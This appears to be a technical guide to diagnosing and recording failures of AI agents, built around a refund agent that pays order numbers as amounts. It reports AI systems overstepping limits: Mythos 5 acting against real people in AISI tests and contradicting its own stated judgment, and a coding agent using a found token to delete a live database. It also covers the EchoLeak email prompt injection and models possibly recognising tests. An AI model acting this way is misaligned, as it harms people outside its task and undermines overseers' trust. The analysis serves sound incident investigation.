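These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o is an old model and was given only the agents' outputs. It did better with the full traces in TraceElephant.

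### When experts disagree

An accuracy score assumes that there is one right answer. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026). They hired three specialists, with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, to examine the same 289 runs independently. The specialists could flag as many steps as they liked, and for each one they wrote down why it contributed to the failure and what the agent should have done instead.

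All three specialists agreed on only 16.2% of the flagged steps. Two agreed on a further 27.8%, and only one specialist flagged the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, if an agent writes code to answer a question it could have looked up on the web, one specialist may blame that decision for the failure, while another finds it reasonable and blames a later bug in the code.

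These shares imply that one expert would agree with about 48% of another's flags on average. Every 100 flagged steps have about 160 individual flags (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1). A second expert would agree with all 48.6 flags on the unanimous steps and half of the 55.6 flags on the steps that two people chose, or 76.4 in total. If a benchmark took its labels from one of these experts, about half of another expert's flags would be marked wrong.

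A score of 30% against a single label therefore understates how useful a diagnosis is, since some of the answers marked wrong are steps that a competent person would also have flagged. Scores on the other benchmarks could still exceed 48%, though. Experts who are allowed to flag several steps will include minor mistakes on which they differ, and they would probably agree more often if they had to choose one, as Chen and colleagues' experts did.

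In and colleagues had models rank the suspect steps and scored each ranking by how closely it matched the experts', instead of marking answers right or wrong. The experts' ranking placed a step higher if more experts had flagged it. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs, against 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on the much shorter runs of generated teams, against 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found models poor at this task mainly because those studies accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but their comparison with Who&When changes the models, the runs and the scoring all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the scoring.

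They recommend collecting several diagnoses. Taking one from each of three different models worked better than taking three from the same model, and the best combinations reached 0.50 and 0.82. Ten diagnoses from one model were also usually better than three. In and colleagues advise against a temperature of zero because it limits variety, but their results show a clear loss only for the smallest model. GPT-5.1 scored the same at zero as at one.

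Re-running can settle some disagreements between experts. If one blames the description of the payment field and another blames the checking agent, the engineer can correct each in turn, re-run, and count the overpayments. Both corrections may well work, in which case the experts did not disagree about the facts and the retailer only has to decide which repairs to make.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

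A model that reads one failed run has to judge each action on its merits. A statistical comparison needs no such judgment, because it looks for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Software testers have long used this method to find faulty lines of code. One standard formula, the Ochiai score, rates the suspiciousness of an action as

s = f / √(F × (f + p))

where F is the number of failed runs, f the number of failed runs that contain the action, and p the number of successful runs that contain it. An action that occurs in every failed run and no successful one scores 1.

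Suppose the engineer compares the 40 faulty refunds with 400 correct ones:

| Action | Faulty runs (of 40) | Correct runs (of 400) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 40 | 400 | 40 / √(40 × 440) = 0.30 |
| Looks up the order a second time | 30 | 20 | 30 / √(40 × 50) = 0.67 |
| Asks for a photo of the damage | 10 | 100 | 10 / √(40 × 110) = 0.15 |

The second look-up stands out, but it can't be the whole cause, because the kettle run failed with only one look-up. It might make the fault more likely by repeating the order number in the model's context. Or long, confusing conversations might cause both the extra look-up and the wrong amount. The engineer can test whether the second look-up contributes by deleting it from the recorded inputs and counting the faults again. The scores help the engineer choose what to test first. They are only useful within one comparison,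 because adding more successful runs lowers them.

FAMAS, a method from 2025, applies this idea to teams of agents. It repeats a failed task many times and compares the runs using its own formula, which also considers how active each agent was. This works well when the task fails fairly often. At the retailer's fault rate, 20 repetitions would probably all succeed, leaving only the original failure to compare them with. The retailer would do better to use the faulty runs it already has.

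### Letting software run the experiment

Software can also propose explanations for a failure and test them. DoVer, a debugging method from December 2025, uses a model to suggest where a run went wrong. It then edits the message or plan at that point and lets the agents continue. In tests with Magentic-One, it turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of its explanations.

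When a failed run succeeds after an investigator edits a step, the original step may not have caused the failure. The edit may contain a hint that helps the agents even though the original step was sound. The run might also have succeeded without the edit, since the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied often solved a task on one attempt after failing it on another. To tell whether the edit helped, an investigator has to run equal numbers of edited and unedited continuations from the same point and compare their success rates.

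The effort this takes depends on the length of the run. A refund agent's run takes a few seconds to continue, so an engineer can repeat it hundreds of times. For a coding agent's run of 100 steps, each continuation may take an hour and need a fresh copy of the files as they were at the chosen step. Investigators of long runs therefore usually have to read the log to narrow down the possible causes before they experiment.

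### Combining many diagnoses

A model that is often wrong about the cause of a single failure can still be useful if it examines many failures. Suppose it names the right component in half of the 40 faulty refunds and spreads its other answers evenly over four other components. It then names the right component about 20 times and each of the others about five times. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all three reading methods correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about single runs. This evidence isn't very strong, because a method that always blamed the busiest agent might have reached the same result.

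*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools built around this idea at IBM. Fifteen detectors check the parts of a run for problems such as contradictory instructions in a prompt, output in the wrong format, or an action that doesn't follow from the stated reasoning. Some detectors are fixed rules, but most use a language model as a judge. Another tool then looks for the cause within a run. A separate tool groups the findings of nine detectors by type, severity and agent, and looks for recurring patterns.

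The grouping is necessary because the detectors raise so many flags. Mulian and colleagues write that the detectors may flag more than 80% of the model calls in a complex workflow. At that rate, many flags must concern harmless flaws, and a single flag is almost no help in explaining why a task failed. A pattern is more informative, for example if one agent's output breaks the required format ten times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

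Mulian and colleagues applied the tools to CUGA, IBM's agent system, on 24 test tasks with 1,940 model calls. The problems they found included planning errors, misnumbered list items and outputs that broke the required format. Output that the next component couldn't read accounted for nearly 38% of task failures in production systems. After the team revised CUGA's prompts and code, mid-sized models such as Llama 4 and Mistral Medium became notably more accurate. This improvement doesn't prove that every diagnosis behind the revision was right.

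### Correlation mistaken for cause

Combining diagnoses removes random errors but not an error that the model makes every time. Palcuie gives an example from Anthropic's operations. Claude's servers keep intermediate results in the KV cache so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. If a fault wipes the cache, the servers have to reprocess many long prompts at once and become overloaded. On the graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors begin, and requests and errors later fall together.

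Each time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, Claude concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects the same confusion in situations that no note covers. New colleagues are also easily persuaded, and might add servers without fixing the fault that wipes the cache.

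Graphs alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, since requests and errors would rise together under both. A better investigator would ask what else each explanation predicts. If demand had risen, the cache would still be working normally, whereas losing the cache should cause a sudden increase in reprocessed prompts. The retailer's engineer needs to test the second look-up in the same way, since it also rises and falls with the fault.

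Claude was much better at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors, and within seconds it found a bug in the image-processing code. It then found that the failing requests all contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period. The errors were a by-product of fraud, but Palcuie would have reported the bug and missed the accounts.

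Palcuie therefore treats the model's "root cause" as a list of candidates. If one candidate is a recent release that is easy to roll back, the team rolls it back and watches whether the errors fall. This can end an incident quickly, but it's a weaker test than a controlled re-run, because the errors might have fallen anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the team reinstated the change on a copy of the system and the errors returned.

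Palcuie's talk describes one engineer's experience, mostly from early 2026, and newer models may be less prone to this mistake. But he has unlimited access to Claude and colleagues who train it, so poor tools or too little use are unlikely to explain his difficulties.

### The UK AISI investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations outside the tests. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

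In that case, the model had described the person it targeted as a simulated part of the exercise. The obvious explanation was that it had misunderstood the situation, in which case it should have stopped once it had good evidence that the person was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by re-running the incident under changed conditions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

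#### What the investigators varied

When an agent's conversation becomes too long, its harness can replace the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The investigators created such a summary at the point just before a key unsanctioned action, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Software without internet access simulated the results of every tool call, so the model couldn't affect anyone.

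Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the person was real and unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. The investigators used random combinations of up to 16 compatible edits. They also gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it directly whether the action would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test, which let them compare its answers with its actions.

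#### How often the behavior recurred

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the action would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The investigators then added a section that explicitly told it not to proceed, and it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

The last comparison changes only the explicit ban, so the ban accounts for the drop from 100% to 12%. With 25 samples, the true rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would normally be in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where it might have more effect.

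These rates aren't comparable with the 9 runs in 43, because the re-runs started just before the action, after the model had settled on its plan, while the original runs started from the beginning. Starting late makes rare behavior easy to reproduce, but it reveals little about how the agent arrived at the plan.

#### What the experiments ruled out

Supplying the missing information didn't stop the behavior, so a lack of information alone can't explain it. The problem also occurred in other runs and with other models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an unsanctioned action in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0–8%.

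Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning, in which the model tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it continue its task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the person was an AI agent because their project contained an instruction file for a coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the person was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have pointed both ways. Weaker Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either.

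For anyone investigating an agent, the most useful finding is probably that a model's answers can differ from its actions. Asking a model why it did something, or what it would do in a given situation, can therefore mislead. Mythos 5 answered a direct question correctly and then did the opposite in the task. Most of the other models also showed a gap, but its size depended on the wording. When the question was only whether the person was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap. If an engineer at the retailer asked the refund agent whether it should ever pay the order number as an amount, it would no doubt answer no.

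#### What remained open

Newer Anthropic models took far fewer unsanctioned actions in the 100 scenarios, or none, but their output was also much more likely to raise the possibility that the scenario was a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at recognizing the test.

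GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. The investigators left it out of the re-runs of the incident because they couldn't be confident that it would act the same way with real tools. Any operator who replaces tools with simulations runs some risk that the agent will notice and act differently. Using recorded results, such as a real payment confirmation, is safer than inventing them, but there will be no recorded result for a call that the agent didn't make the first time.

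Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues had every model's complete written reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to the training process. Similarly, the retailer's engineer could show that "the order value" triggers the fault, but not why the model is prone to misreading it.

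AISI's own choices also contributed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Without internet access, the model couldn't have reached anyone outside the test, whatever it believed about them. AISI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, which it could do without first explaining the model's behavior.

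## Writing the root-cause record and naming the class of bug

Once an engineer at the retailer has traced the wrong refunds to a misleading field description, the team has to write this down. A root-cause record is a searchable account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, what the team changed and how it checked the change. Its main readers are people who weren't involved. Suppose that next spring a supplier reports receiving €7,310.42 for an invoice of €95. The agent that made the payment didn't exist in September, and the engineer on duty has never heard of the kettle refund. The engineer can search only for what is visible so far, which is a payment that is far too large and a trace without errors.

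The reader may also be an agent, and there is some evidence that agents repair faults better when they can consult written accounts of earlier ones. For *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) collected 930 bugs in agents from public forums and code repositories and sorted the fixes into 23 patterns. A language model summarized forum posts in one line each, then merged the summaries for each pattern into a rule that states when the pattern applies and how to change the code. With these rules and a web search, their best repair agent fixed 22 of 37 test bugs. It fixed 15 without the rules and 17 without the web search. The test bugs came from the same collection of posts, so some rules may have contained the answers. That matters less for an incident record, which is supposed to contain the answer when a known fault returns.

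To save tokens, the repair agent first listed the names of the 23 patterns and then opened only the rules that looked relevant. An agent working this way could not judge from the title "Refund incident, September" whether a record was relevant, so the title should state the fault.

### The fields of the record

The record for the refund fault might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Refund agent sometimes pays the order number as the amount |
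| Symptom | Customer receives far more than the price; amount in cents equals the order number; every call reports success |
| Harm | 40 overpayments in one week, about €20,000 in total |
| Timeline | 7 September: new template goes live. 8 September: look-up results begin with the order number. 9 September: first wrong refund. 16 September: an engineer compares payments with orders and finds the fault; the team pauses refunds. 17 September: guard goes live and refunds resume. 18 September: corrected description goes live. |
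| Evidence | Links to the 40 traces, both versions of the template and the re-run results |
| Contributing causes | Template describes the payment field as "the order value" (tested: 118 wrong amounts in 2,000 calls, none with the old wording). Payment tool accepts any amount (visible in the code). Nobody compared payments with orders before 16 September. |
| Ruled out | Order of the look-up result (112 wrong amounts in 2,000 calls with the old order, against 118) |
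| Bug class | Unchecked quantity passed to an irreversible tool |
| Fix | Guard compares each refund with the price paid; description reads "refund amount in cents" again |
| Test | Recorded kettle run; passes if the guard refuses 48213 |
| Components checked | Refund agent: done. Invoice and payout agents: open, due 25 September. |
| Detector | Daily comparison of payments with orders |
| Owner | One named engineer on the payments team |

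The symptom field needs the most care, because people will search by symptom and one fault can have several. When Anthropic's coding agent kept losing its old reasoning in spring 2026, some users complained that it was forgetful, while others reached their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes one bug caused both problems, because each deletion of reasoning also stopped the servers from reusing stored work on the conversation. A record that mentioned only the forgetfulness would not help someone investigating costs.

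Anthropic's review of that spring gives the dates and affected models for each fault, and explains why the company's checks missed them. It says they missed the lost reasoning partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Such details are easy to leave out because they don't explain how the bug works, but the team can use them to decide what to change in its testing.

The refund record gives the evidence for each contributing cause, so a later reader can tell a tested explanation from a guess. Explanations that turned out to be wrong also belong in the record, because the next investigator will probably think of them too.

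The record links to the traces instead of copying the customers' messages, because it should outlast those messages. The links will stop working once the retailer deletes the traces, so the record itself should contain the few values that matter, such as the order number, the amount and the template version.

For a field that can't be completed yet, "Open, due 25 September" is better than a blank, because a later reader could take a blank to mean that the invoice and payout agents were fine.

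### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

A team that lists contributing causes from memory will tend to list the kinds it is used to fixing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a more systematic list, based on methods that investigators in fields such as aviation use for human error. It has three kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the refund fault | Information that helps to test it |
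|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, harness | Harness passes the amount on without a check | System prompt, harness logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | Payment field has an ambiguous description; payment tool accepts any amount | User's request, outside information, each tool's version, instructions, permissions, state and errors |
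| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Model takes the order number for the amount | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws that are visible in an agent's output or behavior, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

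The boundary between system and context can be unclear. For example, the description of the payment field is contextual because it is an instruction for using a tool, but it is also part of the system because the retailer wrote it and it is identical in every run. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor in whichever category best points to a fix, so the team needn't spend long deciding.

They also distinguish between what every incident report should include and what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report should contain:

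- the exact model and system version, with settings such as temperature
- links to public documentation
- the parts of the activity log that aren't sensitive
- each tool's version, abilities, instructions and access requirements

Companies should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and all other components, change logs for each model version, and details of how the agent used each tool, including how it got access and the tool's state before and after. After a severe incident, investigators may also need secure access to the system itself to reconstruct the event. A retailer that rents its model can supply most of this, but only the provider has the training details.

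Public information about an incident often leaves gaps. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could tell that the harness had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized that they weren't and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the activity log and the model's written reasoning.

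The framework links user requests and outside information only to contextual factors, but an engineer also needs them to identify a cognitive error. For example, the refund agent could have misread the order only if the price was in its input.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

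While working on something unrelated, the agent found an access token for Railway in a file on the user's machine. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway's API, which ran the command immediately and had no way to undo it. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard would have taken effect only after 48 hours. The command also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data.

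The cognitive errors are the easiest part to describe. The agent made a decision-making error when it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing another problem. When PocketOS founder Jer Crane asked it to explain, it replied that it had assumed the wrong environment and skipped basic checks. This reply is weak evidence because a model's account of its behavior can differ from what it did, as the AISI investigation showed.

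The contextual factors are better documented. The token gave access to everything in the account, although the task it was created for required much less. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The API lacked the delay that protected dashboard users.

Most of the system factors remain unknown. Railway ran neither the agent nor the model, so it can't establish in its review what the system prompt contained, whether the harness requested approval from anyone, or how training contributed. Cursor, PocketOS and Anthropic would each have had to supply part of the record.

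Railway could still fix several problems without knowing why the model guessed. It extended the 48-hour delay to its API, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

### The trouble with a single root cause

People who wrote about the PocketOS deletion blamed different things. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane spoke of "systemic failures", and Railway pointed to the old interface and the token. These accounts can all be true. Without the token on the disk, the agent could not have sent the command. With a 48-hour delay, someone could have cancelled the deletion. If the agent had checked which environment it was working in, it would probably have stopped. If the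 record named only one of these as the root cause, readers would overlook the others.

Asking what would have happened without a condition also reveals weak explanations. A narrower Railway token, for example, would not necessarily have protected the database. The Daily WTF points out that even the narrowest kind can do anything within one environment, so a token created to change domain settings in the live environment could still have deleted that environment's database.

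In another case, engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) names the root cause as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", which made the software misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev, who later restored the data, also blamed himself for letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish. Correcting the laptop's setup prevents the same mistake from recurring, but requiring a person to approve deletions would also protect the database from other setup mistakes.

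"The model made a mistake" has a similar problem. It is true of so many agent incidents that it explains little about any one of them. The refund agent's model will occasionally write a wrong amount however the field is described, so it is more useful to ask why the code accepted the amount. Sometimes the statement is also false. The three faults behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code were all outside the model. According to Anthropic, they looked like one broad decline because they affected different users at different times.

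*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 reports of bugs that appear only when a model produces a particular kind of output and the harness handles it badly. Developers attributed 39 of the bugs to the model and merged a fix to the harness for 62. For most of the rest, they joined the discussion but did not settle where the fix belonged.

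In one report, OpenAI's coding agent Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record file versions and check them before each edit. A developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The developer may have been right, but users can't retrain the model, so they had no remedy in the meantime.

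A record can also list too many causes. The kettle refund would not have happened if the retailer didn't sell kettles, but the retailer won't stop selling them to prevent such refunds. A condition belongs in the record if its absence would have prevented or reduced the harm and somebody can change it.

Records may become harder to write as agents take over more repair work. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts incidents in which agents try to repair a fault, make it worse and keep trying, so people have to make sense of the fault and the repairs together. The timeline should therefore list every attempted repair, including failed ones, and the person or agent that made it.

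### How broad a bug class should be

A bug class is a set of faults that share one mechanism and can occur in several components. The retailer could describe the refund fault at several levels:

| Candidate class | What it matches in the three agents | Search and test |
|---|---|---|
| Order number used as refund amount | The refund amount | Easy, but they find only the fault that the team has already fixed |
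| Unchecked quantity passed to an irreversible tool | The refund amount, the payout amount and the invoice total | Search for tools with lasting effects and no check on the numbers they receive; test by sending an absurd number to a copy that can't move money |
| Wrong tool argument | Every argument of every tool | No single search or test covers it |

The following spring, a different agent used a supplier number as the amount of a supplier payment. The narrow class would exclude this fault, while the broad class would group it with misspelled names, wrong dates and hundreds of other faults that have no fix in common.

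The middle class is useful only if its terms are defined. A quantity is a number that determines how much of something a tool pays, orders or deletes. It is unchecked if no code compares it with an independent record, such as the price on the order, before the tool runs. A tool is irreversible if the retailer can't undo its effect without someone else's cooperation. Issuing a refund is irreversible because the customer would have to return the money, and sending an invoice becomes irreversible once the customer has paid it. With these definitions, two engineers who read the same code should usually agree on whether it belongs to the class.

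Teams should classify bugs by mechanism, because the same mechanism can produce different symptoms. Chen, Chen and colleagues found 62 bugs in which a model gave a tool an argument that the harness didn't expect or couldn't handle. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, 11 of 12 such bugs caused a crash. In Google's Gemini-CLI, the largest group (13 of 29) caused the agent to repeat the failing action, because the harness often returned the error to the model and let it try again. In CrewAI, another framework, five of seven put a raw error message in the output. A team that classified bugs by symptom would file these under three headings and might fix each group separately.

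Deciding where a class ends still requires judgment. One incident in Chawla and Koul's benchmark is a payout to a substituted account, and an account isn't a quantity. The retailer could broaden the class to "unchecked argument passed to an irreversible tool", but that would include the free text of a message to a customer, which engineers can't check against an independent record. A separate class, "unchecked recipient of an irreversible payment", is probably better, because engineers can check an account against the supplier's or customer's file.

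An incident can also belong to more than one class. The guard stops wrong refunds whatever their source, but the misleading description is a separate fault, and other tools may also have ambiguous descriptions. When a bug needed several kinds of fix, Islam, Raza and Wardat made a separate entry for each, which added 95 entries to their 930 bugs.

As records accumulate, the team should split a class if two of its incidents turn out to need unrelated fixes. If the same fix keeps appearing under two classes, the team should merge them and keep the dropped name as a search term.

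### Studies of real agent bugs

Published taxonomies provide ready-made classes. An early and influential one is MAST, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and developed from runs of seven multi-agent systems. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. Experts who applied it independently reached a kappa of 0.88. The accompanying dataset contains 1,642 runs. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people design these systems, not only from the limits of the models. The runs used older models on benchmark tasks, so the failure frequencies are out of date, but later work has supported the argument about design.

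MAST's labels describe what went wrong in a run, which isn't always what made it fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to successful runs as well as failed ones. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The retailer should therefore compare labels across failed and successful runs, as its engineer did with the second look-up.

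A taxonomy also depends on the systems it was built from. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private information, and finds no counterpart to three of MAST's modes, including loss of conversation history. Other failures appear only in the new setting, such as agents failing to discover one another's abilities.

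Later research has moved from benchmark runs to bugs that developers and users report. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Logic bugs, which include missing guards, were the most common type, making up 22.6% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub.

Islam, Ayon and colleagues' results differ sharply from those of Chen, Chen and colleagues on how often failures are silent. The middle row below combines two of Islam, Ayon and colleagues' categories, "incorrect output" and "silent fail", because both count as silent failures here.

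| Effect | Stack Overflow (Islam, Ayon and colleagues) | GitHub (Islam, Ayon and colleagues) | Chen, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60.6% | 47.0% | 27.8% |
| Wrong result without an error | 18.2% | 20.5% | 42.4% |
| Other or unknown | 21.2% | 32.5% | 29.8% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the samples. Developers often post on Stack Overflow because their code doesn't run. Chen, Chen and colleagues started with 3,037 much-discussed reports from four projects and kept only the 8.4% in which the bug depended on what the model wrote. Neither sample shows how common silent failures are in live systems, because people can report only the failures they notice.

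The refund fault would be an unusual case in both studies. Islam, Ayon and colleagues have a category for wrong arguments, but it excludes wrong values in the right format, such as 48213. They could classify the fault as a logic bug, because a guard is missing, or as a prompting bug, because the instructions are misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues would probably classify it as an unexpected tool argument, but only nine of their 62 bugs of that kind were silent. Developers merged harness fixes for 22 of the 62, and these fixes commonly checked the model's tool calls before running them.

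In *SelfHeal*, only 5–7% of fixes changed a prompt, which suggests that teams should look for a fix in the code before rewording prompts. The share may be higher in deployed systems, because many of the 930 bugs were crashes and installation problems that no prompt could fix. On Stack Overflow, the most common fix (13.1%) was to add a missing operation, such as a step that loads data.

Some bugs lie in software that the operator didn't write. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks and labels each by symptom, root cause, faulty component and trigger. A retailer that uses a framework could add the trigger to its own records, because a bug that appears only under certain conditions is easy to miss when someone else tries to reproduce it.

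People need practice to label bugs consistently. The two doctoral students who labeled the Stack Overflow posts for *When Agents Fail* agreed only slightly at first and moderately after 30% of the posts. They discussed their disagreements at regular intervals, and by the end kappa was at least 0.93 for every kind of label. A small team can get some of the same benefit by keeping two or three worked examples with each class definition.

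Islam, Ayon and colleagues also built an agent to assign the labels. On the Hugging Face posts, it matched 39.4% of the human labels when given only the original question, and 59.3% when also given the replies that contained the solution. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models would very probably do better, but part of the difficulty is that a first report often doesn't contain the cause. An agent can suggest a class when the retailer opens a record, and the engineer should revisit the class once the cause is known.

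## Turning an incident into a regression test

The record of the refund fault lists one test, a replay of the kettle run that passes if the guard blocks the payment of 48213 cents. Before relying on it, the team has to check that it fails on the old version of the system, which had the fault, and passes on the fixed one. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the fault, perhaps because it checks the wrong field. If it fails on both, it will block every release until somebody turns it off. Chawla and Koul also run their tests on a version with a harmless edit, such as a reworded message, to check that the edit doesn't make them fail.

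Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team that owned an incident write the test for it and keep that test in the suite. (CI, continuous integration, means running tests automatically whenever the code changes.) Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams without such tests often find problems only in live use, where "fixing one failure creates others".

A single live re-run of the kettle request wouldn't be a valid test, because the old version handled 99.8% of requests correctly and would probably pass. The retailer's two repairs also need different tests. The guard is ordinary code, so engineers can test it with one recorded run. The corrected field description only changes how often the model writes a wrong amount, so testing it takes many live calls.

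### Replaying the recorded run

Huo and colleagues point out that developers who read traces while debugging rarely turn what they check into automated tests, partly because trace viewers are separate from test runners. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, connects the two by building tests from recordings.

Developers first mark the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. A second run could differ from the first at any of them. Each time the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle removes secrets, then saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so the kettle run's three model calls are stored separately.

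In a full replay, the harness runs again, but no model or tool runs, and every boundary returns its recorded output. This tests the code between the boundaries, such as the part of the harness that parses tool calls from the model's reply. It can't test the guard, which is inside the payment tool.

In a cut-point replay, developers choose some boundaries to run live with new code, and Chronicle serves the others from the record. For the kettle run, only the payment tool needs to be live:

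| Boundary | Source of the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | Record | Look up order 48213 |
| Order look-up | Record | Kettle, €39.00 |
| Model call 2 | Record | Pay 48213 cents |
| Payment tool | Live code | Old version pays, fixed version refuses |
| Model call 3 | Record | "The refund is on its way" |

The test checks whether the payment tool refused. On the fixed version, the closing message is false, but that doesn't matter here because the message comes from the record. If developers also ran the last model call live, the model might respond to the refusal by retrying with the right amount. That is worth testing separately, with repeated runs.

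The test has to fail on the old version, so running it there will make the unguarded tool try to pay €482.13 again. Developers therefore need to run the test against a copy of the payment service that can't move money.

Developers also have to decide where the guard gets the price during the test. Chronicle's replay is faithful only if a boundary's output depends on its recorded input, and the retailer's guard reads the price from an order database that may have archived order 48213 by next spring. The September recording doesn't include the guard's look-up, because the guard didn't exist yet. Developers can instead give the guard the €39.00 from the agent's own look-up. Chawla and Koul's refund guard doesn't have this problem because a flat cap needs no outside data.

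A simpler method is to replace every model and tool call with its recorded result. Chawla and Koul tried this on all six of their incidents, and the test failed on the old code, the fixed code and the harmless edit. The tool never ran, so the recorded unsafe result came back whether or not there was a guard.

#### What the replay tests caught

The cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents. In one of them, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The tests also tolerated 30 unrelated rewordings. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, so these results show that the method works but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

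They then made 192 small alterations to the guarded tools, such as changing a constant or replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counted how many the tests detected. The cut-point tests caught 51, and the tests that replaced every call caught none. None of the 141 alterations that the cut-point tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. No test built from these recordings could have caught the other 110, because they either changed code that the recorded input never reached or left the guard's decision on that input the same.

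Some alterations of this kind could still do harm. Suppose the retailer's guard refuses any refund greater than the price, and a developer accidentally changes this to "greater than or equal to". The guard still refuses 48213, so the kettle test passes. But it now also refuses every full refund, including the €39 that the customer with the broken kettle should get. One recording tests only one input, so the retailer needs several:

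| Case | Price paid | Proposed refund | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, as recorded | €39.00 | €482.13 | Refuse |
| Kettle, correct run | €39.00 | €39.00 | Allow |
| One of two mugs broken | €24.00 | €12.00 | Allow |
| Television with order number 48213 | €700.00 | €482.13 | Refuse |

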